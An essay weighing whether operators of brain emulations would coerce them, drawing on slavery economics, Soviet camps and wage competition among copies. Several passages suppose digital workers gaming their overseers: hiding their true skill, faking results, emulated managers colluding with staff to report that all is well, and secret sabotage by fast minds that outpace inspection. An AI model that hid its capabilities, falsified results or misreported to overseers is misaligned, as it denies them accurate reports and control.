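With the noisy inspection, the operator inflicts 90 units of pain on the average diligent worker to get effort that is as bad for the worker as 10 units of pain. That is terrible for the emulation, but a selfish operator might still choose it because, as the last row shows, the operator has to pay for bonuses, while inflicting pain might cost it almost nothing. Hanson says that noise weakens every kind of incentive, so noise alone is not a reason to prefer rewards.

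Noisy inspection becomes a reason to offer rewards if there is a limit to how much an operator can hurt a worker without making it work worse the next day. If the worst usable punishment is 150, a threat alone cannot produce effort under the noisy inspection, and the operator has to add a bonus of 50 for passing. Cheap copies raise this limit, because ruining one costs the operator little. Hanson's argument therefore relies more on sabotage and clouded thinking than on noise.

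Punishing people more or less at random is worse still for the boss, because effort then doesn't change the chance of punishment, so no penalty is large enough to make them work. VoxEU's *Stalin's no-shirking condition* criticises how Stalin applied his labour laws on similar grounds, and reports that his successors softened the worst of the coercion soon after his death.

### Damage that nobody sees

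In the running example, an emulation costs 60 cents an hour, or $4.80 for an eight-hour day. If its output is worth about that much, a threat that raises output by 10 per cent earns the operator about 48 cents more a day. Suppose the threat also makes the emulation resentful, and each day it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of secretly doing $1,000 worth of damage. The expected loss is $1 a day, about twice what the threat brings in.

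An emulation that sorts questions about lost parcels might never have a chance to do $1,000 worth of damage unseen, but an emulated lawyer could leave a clause out of a contract, and an emulated programmer could leave a hole in the operator's security. Monitors are hard to afford when margins are thin. A reader of Hanson's *The Future of Slavery* on Overcoming Bias calculated that if emulations earned only 0.1 per cent more than they cost to keep, a monitor costing 0.1 per cent as much as the worker would use up the whole surplus.

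Fear can also reduce output without any ill will. John Hare, a reader of Caplan, once employed a prisoner on work release who knew that even a baseless complaint from his boss would send him back to a real cell. The man didn't dare disagree with Hare, who found him more productive when he later did the same work as a free man. This is only one case, but the fear of disagreeing matters in any job where the boss needs to hear that a plan is wrong.

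Short-lived copies have less time to become resentful, but they are also harder to threaten. Once a copy has finished its task badly, keeping it running for another hour to hurt it costs the operator 60 cents and gains nothing from that copy. A copy that understands this may not believe the threat. An operator could follow Caplan's advice and always carry out its threats, then show a recording to later copies. One punishment might frighten thousands of them, but because their minds are similar, it might also anger thousands.

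### How slave owners handled complex work

In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate rights, and describes four ways owners divided them. Under full control, the owner holds all three and uses threats of pain to force particular actions. Galley rowing, silver mining and cotton picking were typically run this way. Under mixed control, the worker decides many details of the job, rarely suffers pain and keeps some income or status. Domestic slaves often worked on these terms, as did slaves in jobs that needed judgement or gave them chances for sabotage or escape. Some eventually bought their freedom.

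Under the debt arrangement, the worker owes money but mostly chooses his own job and home, and the creditor can use pain only in rare situations. Slaves in Southern cities commonly paid their owners a fixed sum plus a share of their earnings. In the fourth arrangement, ransom, the owner sells the rights back to the worker and his associates. The price often becomes a debt held by someone better able to motivate and watch him.

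Debt and fixed payments are useful to an owner who cannot judge the work. An owner who takes a dollar a day from an emulated lawyer only needs to know whether the dollar has arrived. The lawyer knows which files are hard and keeps anything it earns above the dollar by handling them well.

Hanson expects full control to be the most efficient arrangement for some emulation jobs, because the emulation economy would be large and varied. He thinks most jobs would be too complex for full control and would be done better under mixed control or debt. He doubts that enslaving the workers in those jobs would add much, since slavery hurts motivation. He concedes that emulations would be easier than people to monitor and to keep from escaping.

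Studies of slavery support the link between hard-to-watch work and better treatment. In *Slavery and information*, Dari-Mattiacci (2013) built a model in which masters reward slaves whose tasks they cannot easily observe, then compared it with evidence from ancient Rome and the Atlantic world. In both places, slaves in such jobs were more likely to be freed. These workers could not quit, so Caplan's objection to the modern research on motivation does not apply. But the results would also fit Caplan's view if copying emulations removed most of what masters could not observe.

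Fenoaltea, in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, distinguishes effort-intensive work, where the result depends mainly on how hard someone works, from care-intensive work, where it depends on attention. Supervision and pain suit the first better, and ordinary rewards suit the second. He uses this distinction to explain how masters governed slaves, and when they freed them, in mines, workshops, farms and households. It is more useful than skill alone because some simple jobs still require care. A porter carrying glass, for example, may break more of it than he delivers if fear makes him hurry.

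### What economists' models of coercion imply

Caplan's best theoretical support comes from models in which force raises output. Hanson pointed out that most people in history were not slaves, but *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) also counts serfdom and other forced labour. By that wider definition, most work through much of history involved force or the threat of it, so the rarity of outright slavery is weak evidence that coercion is unprofitable.

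In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, an employer has a project that either succeeds or fails. The worker's effort determines the chance of success, *a*, and each increase in *a* is harder for the worker than the last. Before hiring, the employer can spend money on what they call "guns", which include armed guards, confiscated identity papers and courts that favor the employer. Guns reduce what the worker would get by refusing the job from *u* to *u* − *g*. The employer then offers a wage for success and threatens a punishment for failure.

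If the employer increases *g* by one, the worker will accept terms that are worse by one, so the employer can cut the wage for success by one and raise the punishment for failure by one. The difference between succeeding and failing stays the same, so the worker has the same reason to try. The worker is worse off by one whether the project succeeds or fails, but the employer saves money only when it succeeds, because extra pain after a failure brings in nothing. At a given level of effort, each unit of coercion therefore saves the employer *a* on average, before the cost of the guns.

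Coercion saves the employer 90 cents for each dollar of harm to the worker if projects succeed 90 per cent of the time, and 50 cents if they succeed half the time. Coercion is therefore most profitable when the employer wants a lot of effort. It also leads the employer to demand more effort, because each success costs less. Since the chance of success is always below 100 per cent, the employer gains less than the worker loses. More productive employers coerce more, and workers with better alternatives suffer less coercion.

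Whoever controls the computer could easily coerce an emulation, since it cannot leave the hardware. The model therefore predicts harsh terms and hard work, as Caplan does. But it assumes that the employer can tell success from failure, and it leaves out sabotage and the effect of fear on thinking. These are the main points in Hanson's reply.

The worker loses more than the employer gains, so both could be better off if the worker bought its freedom. Workers in the model have no money, but an emulation could borrow some, which would turn Hanson's ransom into a debt. Hanson wondered why American owners had not converted more slaves into debtors, and suggested that either credit markets had failed or full control was especially productive on plantations.

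Economic historians have argued over plantation productivity for decades. Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman claimed in 1974 that Southern slavery was highly productive, and found that owners used rewards as well as whipping. Dari-Mattiacci, in *Slavery and Freedom*, notes that estimates of its advantage over free labour go as high as 70 per cent. Critics such as Paul David and Peter Temin objected to how Fogel and Engerman measured efficiency. Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch stressed that freed people chose to work fewer hours once nobody could force them.

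Acemoglu and Wolitzky agree that coercion raised effort, but think their model fits Ransom and Sutch's account better. It explains why work gangs disappeared from the fields after the Civil War, which had puzzled Fogel and Engerman. Free workers would have wanted more pay for the extra effort than the extra output was worth, so planters could not profitably hire them to keep producing it. On either account, the 70 per cent figure concerns field work that an overseer could watch, and is little evidence of how an emulated lawyer would respond to threats.

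Copying would make workers abundant, which has two opposite effects on coercion in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model. Abundance lowers the price of what workers produce, which makes coercion less profitable, but it also worsens their alternatives, which makes coercion easier. Coercion increases only if the value of their alternatives falls by more than the price of their output.

Hesse Kassel, another reader of Caplan, argued that slaves should always produce at least as much as free workers, because their owner can offer every reward that a free employer can and can also threaten them. But the power to punish can change how workers respond to rewards. A slave who finds a faster way to do the job has reason to hide it, because the owner may raise the quota. Similarly, in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, workers invest too little in skills that are useful only to their present master, because being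 more productive for him brings more coercion. An emulation could likewise be better off if its operator never found out how skilled it had become.

### Stalin's scientists and Stalin's camps

The Soviet atomic scientists are Caplan's strongest example because their work was as complex as any. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Fear partly explains the speed, but spies had also supplied the American plutonium design, which the first Soviet bomb closely followed, and Stalin rewarded the leading scientists generously. The American project had taken about three years, with no bomb to copy and scientists who could resign. So the Soviet case shows that people can do difficult science under threat, but not that the threat made them faster.

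Prison laboratories are a cleaner test because their staff were convicts. From 1930, the secret police set up design bureaus for imprisoned engineers, and in 1932 they opened a laboratory in Suzdal where plague specialists had to work on biological weapons. Shevyrin's *Unknown Pages of Scientists' Courts Special Design Offices* examines wartime bureaus in the Molotov region, where engineers produced important defence inventions despite false accusations, harsh interrogations and years of captivity. This is incomplete evidence against Hanson's view that threats help only with routine physical labour, since nobody knows what the same engineers would have invented as free men. They also had something to gain, because life in a prison laboratory was usually much better than in an ordinary camp.

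Caplan dismissed the ordinary camps as evidence because their aim was to punish. That objection does not apply to Norilsk, an Arctic mining camp whose nickel the state badly needed. *Coercion versus Motivation*, by Borodkin and Ertz, describes how the camp's managers drove prisoners. In 1942, production and construction workers averaged 349 days of work, 32 more than planned. But the managers also used material rewards, and gave prisoners in skilled posts better rations. *Trading Effort for Freedom*, by Ertz, describes credits used elsewhere in the camp system that shortened a prisoner's sentence if he met or exceeded his plan.

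Norilsk's managers also preferred not to depend on prisoners for expert work. In construction, only 3 to 5 per cent of prisoners held engineering or technical jobs, compared with 30 per cent of free workers. Free recruits who signed three-year contracts in the late 1940s received double pay and a six-month paid holiday. This seems to support Hanson, but free and forced labour were not clearly separate. By the camp director's own figures for 1950, about four-fifths of the "free" workers were former convicts or exiles of some kind.

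When war broke out in 1941, the managers removed prisoners from management posts, perhaps because they feared sabotage and perhaps to give the jobs to party officials avoiding the front. From 1943, they let prisoners do specialist work again.

Threats also encouraged cheating. Gulag prisoners called faking the results of their work *tukhta*. Welsh sees it as a form of resistance that arose in response to the camps' methods of auditing labour. The earlier example shows why harsh penalties can make this worse. Under the noisy inspection, the operator needs a penalty of 200 to make hard work worthwhile for a worker. Suppose faking a good result is as burdensome to the worker as a penalty of 15 and raises the result's chance of passing from 50 to 95 per cent. Faking is then worthwhile at any penalty above 33. At a penalty of 200, hard work reduces the worker's expected punishment by only 10,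 while faking reduces it by 90, so workers have more reason to fake results than to work hard.

Rewards can also fail. Sokolov reports in *Forced Labor in Soviet Industry* that the Stakhanovite campaign of 1935 and 1936, which celebrated individual feats of labour, did not raise productivity. After the Great Terror of 1937 and 1938, the state relied more on force, but Sokolov finds that no single method fully replaced the others.

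### Supervising a mind that runs a thousand times faster

An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed experiences about 2.7 years between daily inspections. Peter McCluskey raised this problem in reply to Caplan's five steps. He compared such workers to sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries, whose employers could not check on them for years. He thought the gap could amount to millennia of work for the fastest managers.

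The operator can record everything, but somebody has to review the recording. At 1,000 times human speed, a single emulation produces 24,000 hours of experience in one day, and a person who watched for eight hours would see one hour in every 3,000. The operator could instead pause the emulation for inspection. One of its days takes 86 seconds, so a five-minute check after each one would reduce its effective speed to about 224 times human speed. With a five-minute check after each of its months, it would keep about 90 per cent of its speed, but it would have a month in which to hide a mistake or develop a grudge.

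Emulated supervisors could keep up with emulated workers. But someone would have to supervise them too, and Hanson notes in Overcoming Bias that it is hard to give lower bosses good incentives when higher bosses can't see clearly what is going on. McCluskey expected emulated managers to empathize with their staff for the same reasons human managers do. They might also agree with the workers on an easy pace and report that all was well. McCluskey thought a firm that kept close human control would be too rigid to compete with one that gave its managers more discretion.

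Ordinary software is probably Caplan's best answer to the speed problem. A program can check a fast worker's output as quickly as the worker produces it, without sympathy or boredom, if it can recognise good work. Checking is far easier than doing for some tasks, such as finding a proof, but for tasks such as advising a client, a program that could reliably judge the result might be able to do most of the job itself.

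### Which jobs suit threats

Caplan's argument works best when emulations have no access to anything valuable and do uniform tasks that software can check completely and immediately, such as copying figures from receipts into a database. A test on a few dozen copies would show what every other copy can do, and a copy that fell short would have few excuses and few ways to cheat. Even here, threats may add little to output, because Bostrom's short-lived workers start each task rested and keen. Such tasks are also among the first that ordinary software would take over.

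Caplan's argument also applies to some inventive work. Hanson treats complex jobs as a group, but some of them have results that are easy to test. A test can show whether a bomb works, and a program can check a formal proof line by line. An operator could isolate an emulated mathematician with only its problem, much as the Soviet state isolated its imprisoned engineers, and demand a proof. But if the mathematician fails, the operator won't know whether it was lazy or the problem was too hard.

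Hanson is right about work whose quality becomes clear late, if at all, and about workers who could do serious damage without being noticed. Examples include a trial lawyer, a programmer with access to the operator's own systems and a manager in charge of a thousand other emulations. Their operators would have good reason to offer them a share of the earnings, some leisure or a chance to buy their freedom. The faster these emulations ran, the stronger that reason would be, unless the operator had equally fast supervisors it could trust.

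## Wages near running cost and the selection of willing workers

An operator can offer an emulation a share of its earnings only if it earns more than it costs to run. In his 1994 article, Hanson argued that most emulations would earn very little more, because willing minds would keep agreeing to be copied until wages fell to near that cost.

He starts with an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care either way whether there are more minds like hers. Somebody offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would start with nothing. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. Since the copy can work as a lawyer, that depends mostly on what lawyers earn. She may agree even if the copy has to start in debt, as long as its wage also covers the repayments. Her rule is to accept another copy whenever

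*w* ≥ *c* + *d* + *m*,

where *w* is the hourly wage, *c* is the running cost, *d* is the repayment on any loan that the running cost doesn't already include, and *m* is the least she wants the copy to have on top.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the running cost is 60 cents an hour, the repayment is 5 cents and her minimum is 10 cents. She then accepts copies at any wage of 75 cents or more. If lawyers now earn $50 an hour, she has as much reason to accept the thousandth copy as the first, and her copies reason the same way. Copying continues until the growing number of lawyers pushes the wage down to 75 cents. If customers spend $1 million an hour on contract work whatever its price, the number of lawyers at work rises from 20,000 to about 1.33 million. One lawyer could produce that many copies by doubling 21 times. Anyone who wants more than 75 cents an hour loses the job, so nearly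 all the working lawyers are eventually copies of her.

The average emulation's attitude therefore has little effect on wages. If 999 out of a thousand emulated lawyers refused to be copied on these terms, the wage would still fall. Hanson thought a few willing minds in each trade would be enough, provided there were too many of them to conspire to keep wages up. If no emulation knew a trade yet, copies would borrow to learn it, and the wage would also have to cover that loan.

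In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes at Econlib, Hanson predicts that wages would fall to "near the full cost of the computer hardware". Talented workers would no longer earn a premium, because a brilliant lawyer is as easy to copy as a mediocre one. Pay would still vary to cover training costs. Employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now, since lawyers would no longer cost much more than janitors.

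Hanson assumes that emulations have not organised to avoid competing with each other. This may not hold if most workers are copies of a few dozen people, as he thinks possible, because only a few dozen families would have to agree on a price. Any one of them could still break the agreement and take the whole market. The blog Bayesian Investor predicts that emulations will restrain wage competition somewhat, though less than they would like. It raises the question of whether wages would then be 1 per cent or 50 per cent above subsistence, and interprets Hanson as hinting at 50.

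If another capable mind will accept 1 cent for each copy, the wage falls to 66 cents and its copies replace those of the lawyer who wanted 10 cents. Hanson describes two limits that could stop this fall. Wages reach a "values" limit if no capable mind will accept less, and a subsistence limit if a worse standard of living would reduce an emulation's output so much that it could no longer afford even that standard. He expects lenders to speed up the fall by seeking out capable people with extreme and pliable values, who are the most likely to repay. But he doesn't expect emulations to become as poor as possible. Minds that copy themselves because they enjoy it would multiply for a while, but would eventually lose out to minds that spend on skills, or even on leisure, when that is profitable.

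### When owning a worker gains nothing

Low wages may protect emulations from slavery, because an owner gains little by enslaving a worker who earns barely more than subsistence. *The Causes of Slavery* (Domar 1969) develops this idea from the history of Russian serfdom. Where good land is free, a peasant can earn as much on his own farm as he would produce for a landlord. A landlord who has to match that income keeps nothing for himself, so he can live off peasants' work only if they are not allowed to leave. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work cannot all exist together, though any two of them can.

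He also worked out when an owner would gain by freeing slaves and hiring free workers. Let *P*f and *P*s be what a free worker and a slave produce, *W*f the free worker's wage, and *W*s the cost of keeping and supervising the slave. Freeing the slave pays only if

*P*f − *P*s > *W*f − *W*s.

When land is plentiful and wages are high, a free worker costs much more than a slave, so an owner keeps his slaves even if free workers would produce more. As the population grows and wages fall to subsistence, the difference in cost shrinks to almost nothing. A free worker is probably also less trouble, so owning people becomes pointless.

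Russia fits the first half of the argument. Its peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. In between, conquests along the Volga opened up good land, peasants left the old estates to farm it, and the state needed landowners to fight its wars. Domar thought the American South fitted his hypothesis so easily that the hypothesis was hardly needed. *Was Domar Right?*, by Klein and Ogilvie, provides the best statistical support. It studied 11,349 Bohemian serf villages in 1757 and found that more land per worker increased coercion on balance, though the effect weakened as land grew more plentiful.

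England after the Black Death is the main counterexample to Domar. The plague made labour scarce from 1348, yet serfdom did not return. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* presents the historian Michael Postan's work as an empirical challenge to Domar. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, scarcity can increase or reduce coercion, because it also improves workers' alternatives. Domar found no economic explanation for the English case that satisfied him. He suggested that landlords who had lost most of their peasants wanted the remaining peasants to be free to move, so landlords could not unite behind serfdom. He was also puzzled that the American North, which had plenty of land, never used slaves in large numbers. In Conning's model, from *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom and the Roads to Agrarian Capitalism*, the outcome also depends on technology and on who holds the land to begin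 with.

Emulations would be plentiful, so the second half of Domar's argument matters more for them. The Black Death is not evidence against this half. Serfdom in Western Europe had been declining by 1300, after a long rise in population, as he would predict. This evidence is weaker than the Bohemian study's evidence for the first half. Domar also allowed that owners in a crowded society might keep slaves for prestige, or because slaves are more reliable than hired workers.

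Hanson's survey of slavery is unreliable on how common it was. At Overcoming Bias, he puts slaves at about 10 per cent of the population in the American South, but the 1860 census counted about a third of the people in the slave states as slaves. Hansen (2016) replied in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* that some of the survey's statements are wrong and others are open to dispute.

A reader of that survey applied Domar's argument to emulations. In the table's example, an emulation costs 60 cents an hour to run, 24 hours a day, and its output is worth 0.1 per cent more than that. Supervising an enslaved emulation costs 0.2 per cent of its running cost.

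| | Per year |
|---|---|
| Value of output | $5,261.26 |
| Running cost | $5,256.00 |
| Supervision | $10.51 |
| Owner's result | −$5.25 |

An employer who pays a free emulation a wage equal to its output breaks even, so the slave owner does worse even if both workers produce the same amount. The enslaved emulation would have to produce about 0.1 per cent more than the free one for its owner to break even.

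Threats might be profitable. If they raised output by 10 per cent, the owner would gain $526 a year, about fifty times the cost of supervision. Domar's argument rules out profit from taking a worker's surplus, but not from forcing the worker to do more. Selection reduces this incentive a little, because emulations that won their jobs by being the most willing may already be working about as hard as they can. The thin margin is also bad for emulations in one way, because an operator who earns $5 a year from an emulation loses almost nothing by switching it off.

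### Training costs leave something to own

Another passage in the 1994 article weakens the case that slavery would not pay. Hanson compares trained emulations to software, which companies sell for far more than the cost of one more copy because they have to recover the cost of writing it. Emulations' work might likewise sell for substantially more than the cost of running them, to pay for their training, and a slave owner could keep the surplus.

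Even a small training charge can exceed the cost of supervision. In the earlier example, spreading a $1 billion cost of scanning and training over a million lawyers added 2 cents to each hour of work. That is 3.3 per cent of the running cost and about seventeen times the cost of supervision in the table. Each copy that works around the clock brings in $175 a year above its running cost, so a million copies bring in $175 million above theirs. The charge would fall below the cost of supervision only if the operator spread the billion over more than about 17 million copies. If Bayesian Investor has read Hanson correctly and wages stand 50 per cent above subsistence, the surplus is $2,628 a year per copy, and Domar's argument gives no reason to think an emulation is protected.

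An investor who paid for the training needs this surplus to recover the billion, and competition may leave only an ordinary profit after that. Someone who acquires the snapshot without paying for the training keeps the whole surplus. Slavery would therefore be most profitable for someone who steals a snapshot, or who controls one after the training costs have been recovered.

An investor can collect the surplus without controlling an emulation's whole life. Under Hanson's debt arrangement, the emulation could owe 2 cents for every hour it works, and the investor would gain little from controlling how it spends its day unless that raised output. But the investor does need to control copying. If each trained lawyer could copy itself at will and sell the copy's work for 60 cents, the price would fall and nobody would recover the training cost. Hanson therefore expects some families of copies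 to decide centrally how many to make.

### Poor without being hurt

Low wages are not in themselves mistreatment. Poverty limits what an emulation can buy, while mistreatment depends on what its operator does to it or fails to provide. An emulation that earns only its running cost could work in a comfortable room and be free to leave, and one that lives in a virtual palace could be tortured there.

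In a passage that Caplan quotes at Econlib, Hanson says poor emulations would spend much of their time working but "need not suffer" hunger, exhaustion, pain or sickness, and could have excellent entertainment in their free time. Being poor would also hurt their pride less than it does in a rich society, since most of their neighbours would be poor too. He adds that almost every animal, and almost every human until a few hundred years ago, lived on something close to a subsistence wage. Caplan replies that no middle-class parent would be comforted to hear this about a child's future. This is a fair objection to Hanson's reassurance, but it doesn't show that poor emulations would suffer. A commenter in *Superintelligence 18* similarly observes that most humans who ever lived were poor but did not live like slaves.

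Another commenter there objects that emulations could keep their luxurious surroundings only if these did not distract them from work. Emulations indifferent to comfort would otherwise take their jobs. Hanson had predicted something similar in 1994, when he expected competition to eliminate "frills" that do not contribute proportionally to long-term productivity. Some comforts would still survive because they cost nothing, as rough figures for an emulation that costs 60 cents an hour show:

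| Comfort | Extra cost per hour of work | Survives competition if |
|---|---|---|
| No hunger or toothache | none | it does not reduce output |
| A fine view that a million emulations share | almost none | it does not distract |
| A private virtual house | 0.3 cents | it raises output by 0.5% |
| Four hours of leisure for every twenty of work | 12 cents | it raises output by 20% |

An operator doesn't have to pay to keep an emulation free of hunger, since software can give the brain model the signals of having eaten. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines emulations working in mountaintop palaces and beside lagoons, because virtual scenery could also be fairly cheap.

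Leisure is harder to protect because it uses running time that the emulation could sell. A reader at Overcoming Bias points out that foragers can afford to play because more hunting would only tire them and exhaust the land. The reader adds that foragers are not really living at subsistence if leisure counts as wealth. An emulation that can always sell another hour has no such free time. People have put up with long hours before. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson reports that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850. That still left them more than 90 hours a week for everything else. Competition would leave far less to an emulation that doesn't need to rest.

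A poor emulation that controls its own speed could also cut its spending by running more slowly, unless memory is its main expense. Hanson, writing at Overcoming Bias, expects some emulations to slow down and stay free where poor people in the past might have fallen into slavery.

Poverty makes neglect more likely, though it gives an operator no reason to hurt anyone. At a wage of 60 cents, any comfort that costs money must raise output by enough to cover its cost. This is true even when the emulation is its own operator, because it has no savings to spend on itself.

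Hanson argues that falling wealth per copy would not be bad from the emulations' point of view, because they would have chosen many poorer copies over one rich one, much as parents accept the expense of children. But the original lawyer makes that choice and keeps her possessions, while the copy starts with nothing and may owe money.

### Caplan's robot-like workers

Competition on wages favours minds that want to be copied and don't ask for much. Caplan expects operators to look for more extreme traits, and asks at Econlib why emulations would not mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" people, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". In another post there (2016), he says the entire analysis depends on which people get emulated, and that if operators copy such people and treat them as slaves, at least 90 per cent of the details in Hanson's book are wrong. The disagreement matters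 for how operators would behave, because workers who never resist need no threats but are also easy to neglect.

Caplan's main argument, in *Robin's Turing Test* (Bet On It), is that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend anything on frightening them. He adds that owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" for this reason. The example shows that owners valued obedience in the slaves they already had, but not how much skill they would have given up to get it.

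In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson answers that the most productive people he knows are "not remotely" robot-like, and asks Caplan to name workers who are. At Overcoming Bias, he also reports that docility belongs to a group of traits called passivity, and that in the standard five-trait model of personality, passive people tend to be more neurotic, more agreeable and less open to new ideas. Neurotic people are less productive in most jobs and agreeable people are more productive, while the effect of openness depends on the job. He found no data on docility among slaves, and concludes that neither slave owners in the past nor employers today put much weight on it. However, he says in his own summary of Southern slave prices that buyers valued a guarantee that a slave would not run away, which qualifies this conclusion.

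These averages are weak evidence about emulations, because an operator needs only a few people and can choose unusual ones. If one person in a thousand is talented enough for the job, one in a thousand is docile enough, and the two traits are unrelated, then one in a million has both, or about 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. The operator would have to trade talent for docility only if talented people were far less likely to be docile. Hanson's observation about the most productive people he knows would matter more if the traits that make them productive also make them hard to command, or if few people volunteered for scanning. He expects the first volunteers to be successful people at the peak of their careers, in a world that forbids slavery.

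The value of docility depends on the job. If it only saves a supervision cost of 0.2 per cent, an operator should reject a docile worker who produces even half a per cent less. But in the earlier example of a resentful emulation that might secretly do $1,000 of damage, the expected loss was $1 a day, or about a fifth of the cost of running it for eight hours. A worker who would never do such damage could be much less talented and still be the better choice. Loyalty prevents this loss, but a docile worker is not necessarily loyal. It may obey a thief as readily as its operator, or keep quiet when it sees a plan going wrong.

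Competition on wages doesn't directly select for docility. A quarrelsome novelist who loves to write might accept a lower wage than a meek clerk who dislikes the office. In *Superintelligence 18*, a commenter dismisses the idea of selecting people who would donate everything to an employer, because at subsistence wages they would have little to donate. Employers only need people who agree to be copied knowing the pay will be low. Caplan would need another reason why operators would eliminate personality. Hanson tried to supply one in Overcoming Bias' *My Caplan Turing Test*, where he set out Caplan's view as well as he could. He suggested that people might enjoy dominating creatures they do not respect, and might force emulations to be extremely docile even if it made them less productive. Operators seeking profit would then have a reason not to treat emulations this way.

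### Whether the selected workers would be happy

Minds that accept low wages do not necessarily enjoy their lives. One might accept because it loves the work and another because it is terrified of not existing, and no one could tell which from the wage alone.

In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, Bostrom warns against judging an emulation's happiness by how we would feel in its place. Its owners could adjust its mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery, so in an unregulated market its happiness would depend on which moods get the most work done. Most people in surveys describe themselves as fairly happy, averaging 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, which suggests that moderate happiness was useful to human minds in the past. But he thinks the reason may not apply to emulations. For example, happiness may have shown the rest of the group that a person was healthy and well liked.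 A worker with no need to impress anyone might do better with an anxious determination not to make mistakes. He compares the worst case to running on a steep treadmill for decades, with death as the next break. If joyful eagerness were the most productive mood in most jobs, the emulation economy "could be quite paradisiacal". He says we do not know which of these moods would be more productive.

Selection by wage adds another danger, because the mind that accepts the lowest wage may be the one that most underestimates what it needs. For example, a thousand equally able lawyers might each actually need 20 cents an hour above running cost to find a copy's life worth living. They have never lived that life, so they have to guess the figure. If their guesses follow a bell curve centred on 20 cents with a standard deviation of 5 cents, the lowest guess will be about 16 cents too low on average.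 The lawyer who makes that guess will accept 4 cents above running cost, and her copies will fill the trade, even though their lives are not worth living by their own standards.

People who misjudge a job in this way usually learn from it. The lawyer's copies would learn too, but the operator can keep making new ones from a snapshot taken before they learned. The operator could tell each new copy what earlier ones had reported, but it has no financial reason to do so if this would make the copy ask for more pay.

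Over a longer period, competition might remove the minds' capacity to feel anything. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines emulations that buy arithmetic from a specialist firm, then language, and eventually decisions about their own lives. Those that keep doing everything themselves lose out to cheaper rivals. The result may be a rich and complicated economy in which nobody is conscious. In a milder version, the workers stay conscious but do only drab, repetitive work, because play and friendship no longer help anyone compete.

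Bostrom presents these as possibilities, not forecasts. He allows that the most efficient combination of abilities may be roughly a human mind, because parts from different minds may not work together. When a reader at Econlib proposed keeping an emulation's intellect and eliminating its self-awareness, Hanson answered that we know of no part of the brain we could remove to do this and leave the rest working. A shift to workers that aren't conscious would end mistreatment because there would be nobody left to mistreat, but Bostrom regards that outcome as a catastrophe.

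### A mind that does not object

Bostrom notes that even if every worker were always content, the outcome might still be deeply objectionable on other grounds, though moral theories disagree about which ones.

One can reasonably argue that a contented worker has no complaint. If the work has to be done, it seems better to give it to a mind that likes it than to one that hates it. Philosophers often distrust contentment when people have learned to want only what they can get, as a prisoner may stop wanting to go outside. But a mind selected because it already loved contract law has not had to give up any earlier wish.

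Selection does not guarantee that sort of mind, however. An operator who copies whoever complains least will get some workers who enjoy the job, others who suffer in silence, and perhaps some who think they deserve nothing. Suppose an operator promises a meek clerk 65 cents an hour but pays 60, and the clerk never asks for the rest. The operator has still cheated the clerk, and picking a clerk it knew would not ask makes the cheating worse. So a mind can be wronged without objecting, at least when someone breaks a promise to it or causes it pain that it doesn't report.

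The harder case is an emulation that understands its situation, receives what its operator promised and enjoys its work. It may have no complaint about its current treatment, but if its operator owns it, it has no protection if that treatment later changes. Some people think it is wrong to have such power over another person even if the owner never uses it, while others would say that nothing bad has happened until the owner does.

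An operator could test whether its workers are content by giving some copies enough money to run for a year without working and letting them choose what to do. If most of them continued their contracts, they would probably be doing what they liked. At 60 cents an hour, the test would cost $5,256 a copy, or about half a million dollars for a hundred copies. An operator with a million workers could easily afford this, but one that cares only about profit has no reason to run the test.

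## What competition between operators would do

An operator whose workers cannot leave has no financial reason to find out whether they are content. If they could move to a rival, the operator might check to avoid losing them. Competition between operators could therefore protect emulations even if nobody cared about them. It could also make their lives worse, because an operator that spends less on its workers can charge customers less. The outcome depends mostly on whether workers can leave and whether customers can see how an operator treats its workers.

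### Protection as a business

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, makes the most detailed case for competition. He uses the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, under which one person is vulnerable to another if she needs something to flourish and can get it only from him, and he is free to withhold it. An emulation needs computing time even to exist. If a single operator supplies it and answers to nobody, the emulation is about as dependent as a small child, but with an adult's mind and perhaps for its whole life. It would be less vulnerable if it had more suppliers, or if somebody limited what each supplier could refuse.

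Most proposals try to limit what the operator can do. Chomanski considers inspectors, review boards like those that approve medical research, and licences for people who make emulations. He doubts that any of these would work, because the people running them would be as self-interested and ill-informed as the operators. He cites studies that found no effect of child-protection investigations on children's wellbeing, and others that found no workable way to measure whether review boards protect anyone. The same objection applies to Sandberg's suggestion that emulations should own their hardware, since somebody has to enforce the ownership. Chomanski expects most voters to know and care too little about emulations to hold the enforcers to account.

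Chomanski proposes private protection agencies. Emulations that earn money would spend some of it on security, and agencies would compete for their business. Each agency would have a reason to look for mistreated emulations, because every one it found would be a possible customer. Chomanski thinks agencies might even find secret laboratories by their electricity use. He also suggests letting emulations choose their citizenship, so that governments would have to offer good conditions to attract them as taxpayers.

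This plan would most help emulations that already own themselves. An emulation whose owner keeps everything it earns cannot pay an agency. Even a free emulation has only about $5 a year to spend if its wage is 0.1 per cent above its running cost. A million copies of one mind could pool their money and hire an agency for $5 million, but the agency would need some control over their hardware to protect them, and it could abuse that control. Chomanski cites evidence against public inspectors but none for private ones. He calls his proposals schematic and says he is not sure how to stop governments from competing for research by narrowing their definition of abuse.

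Chomanski concedes that agencies would probably not help an emulated cat or mouse, which could not sign a contract or explain what it wanted. He would let other people sue on its behalf and keep part of the damages. This would reward people for finding abuse, but it would also give them a reason to hope for it. He suggests that companies that insure the makers of emulations against liability might limit this temptation. These insurers would also have a reason to inspect their clients, because they would have to pay the damages. The same arrangement could help human emulations that have no money of their own.

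### Finding people to scan

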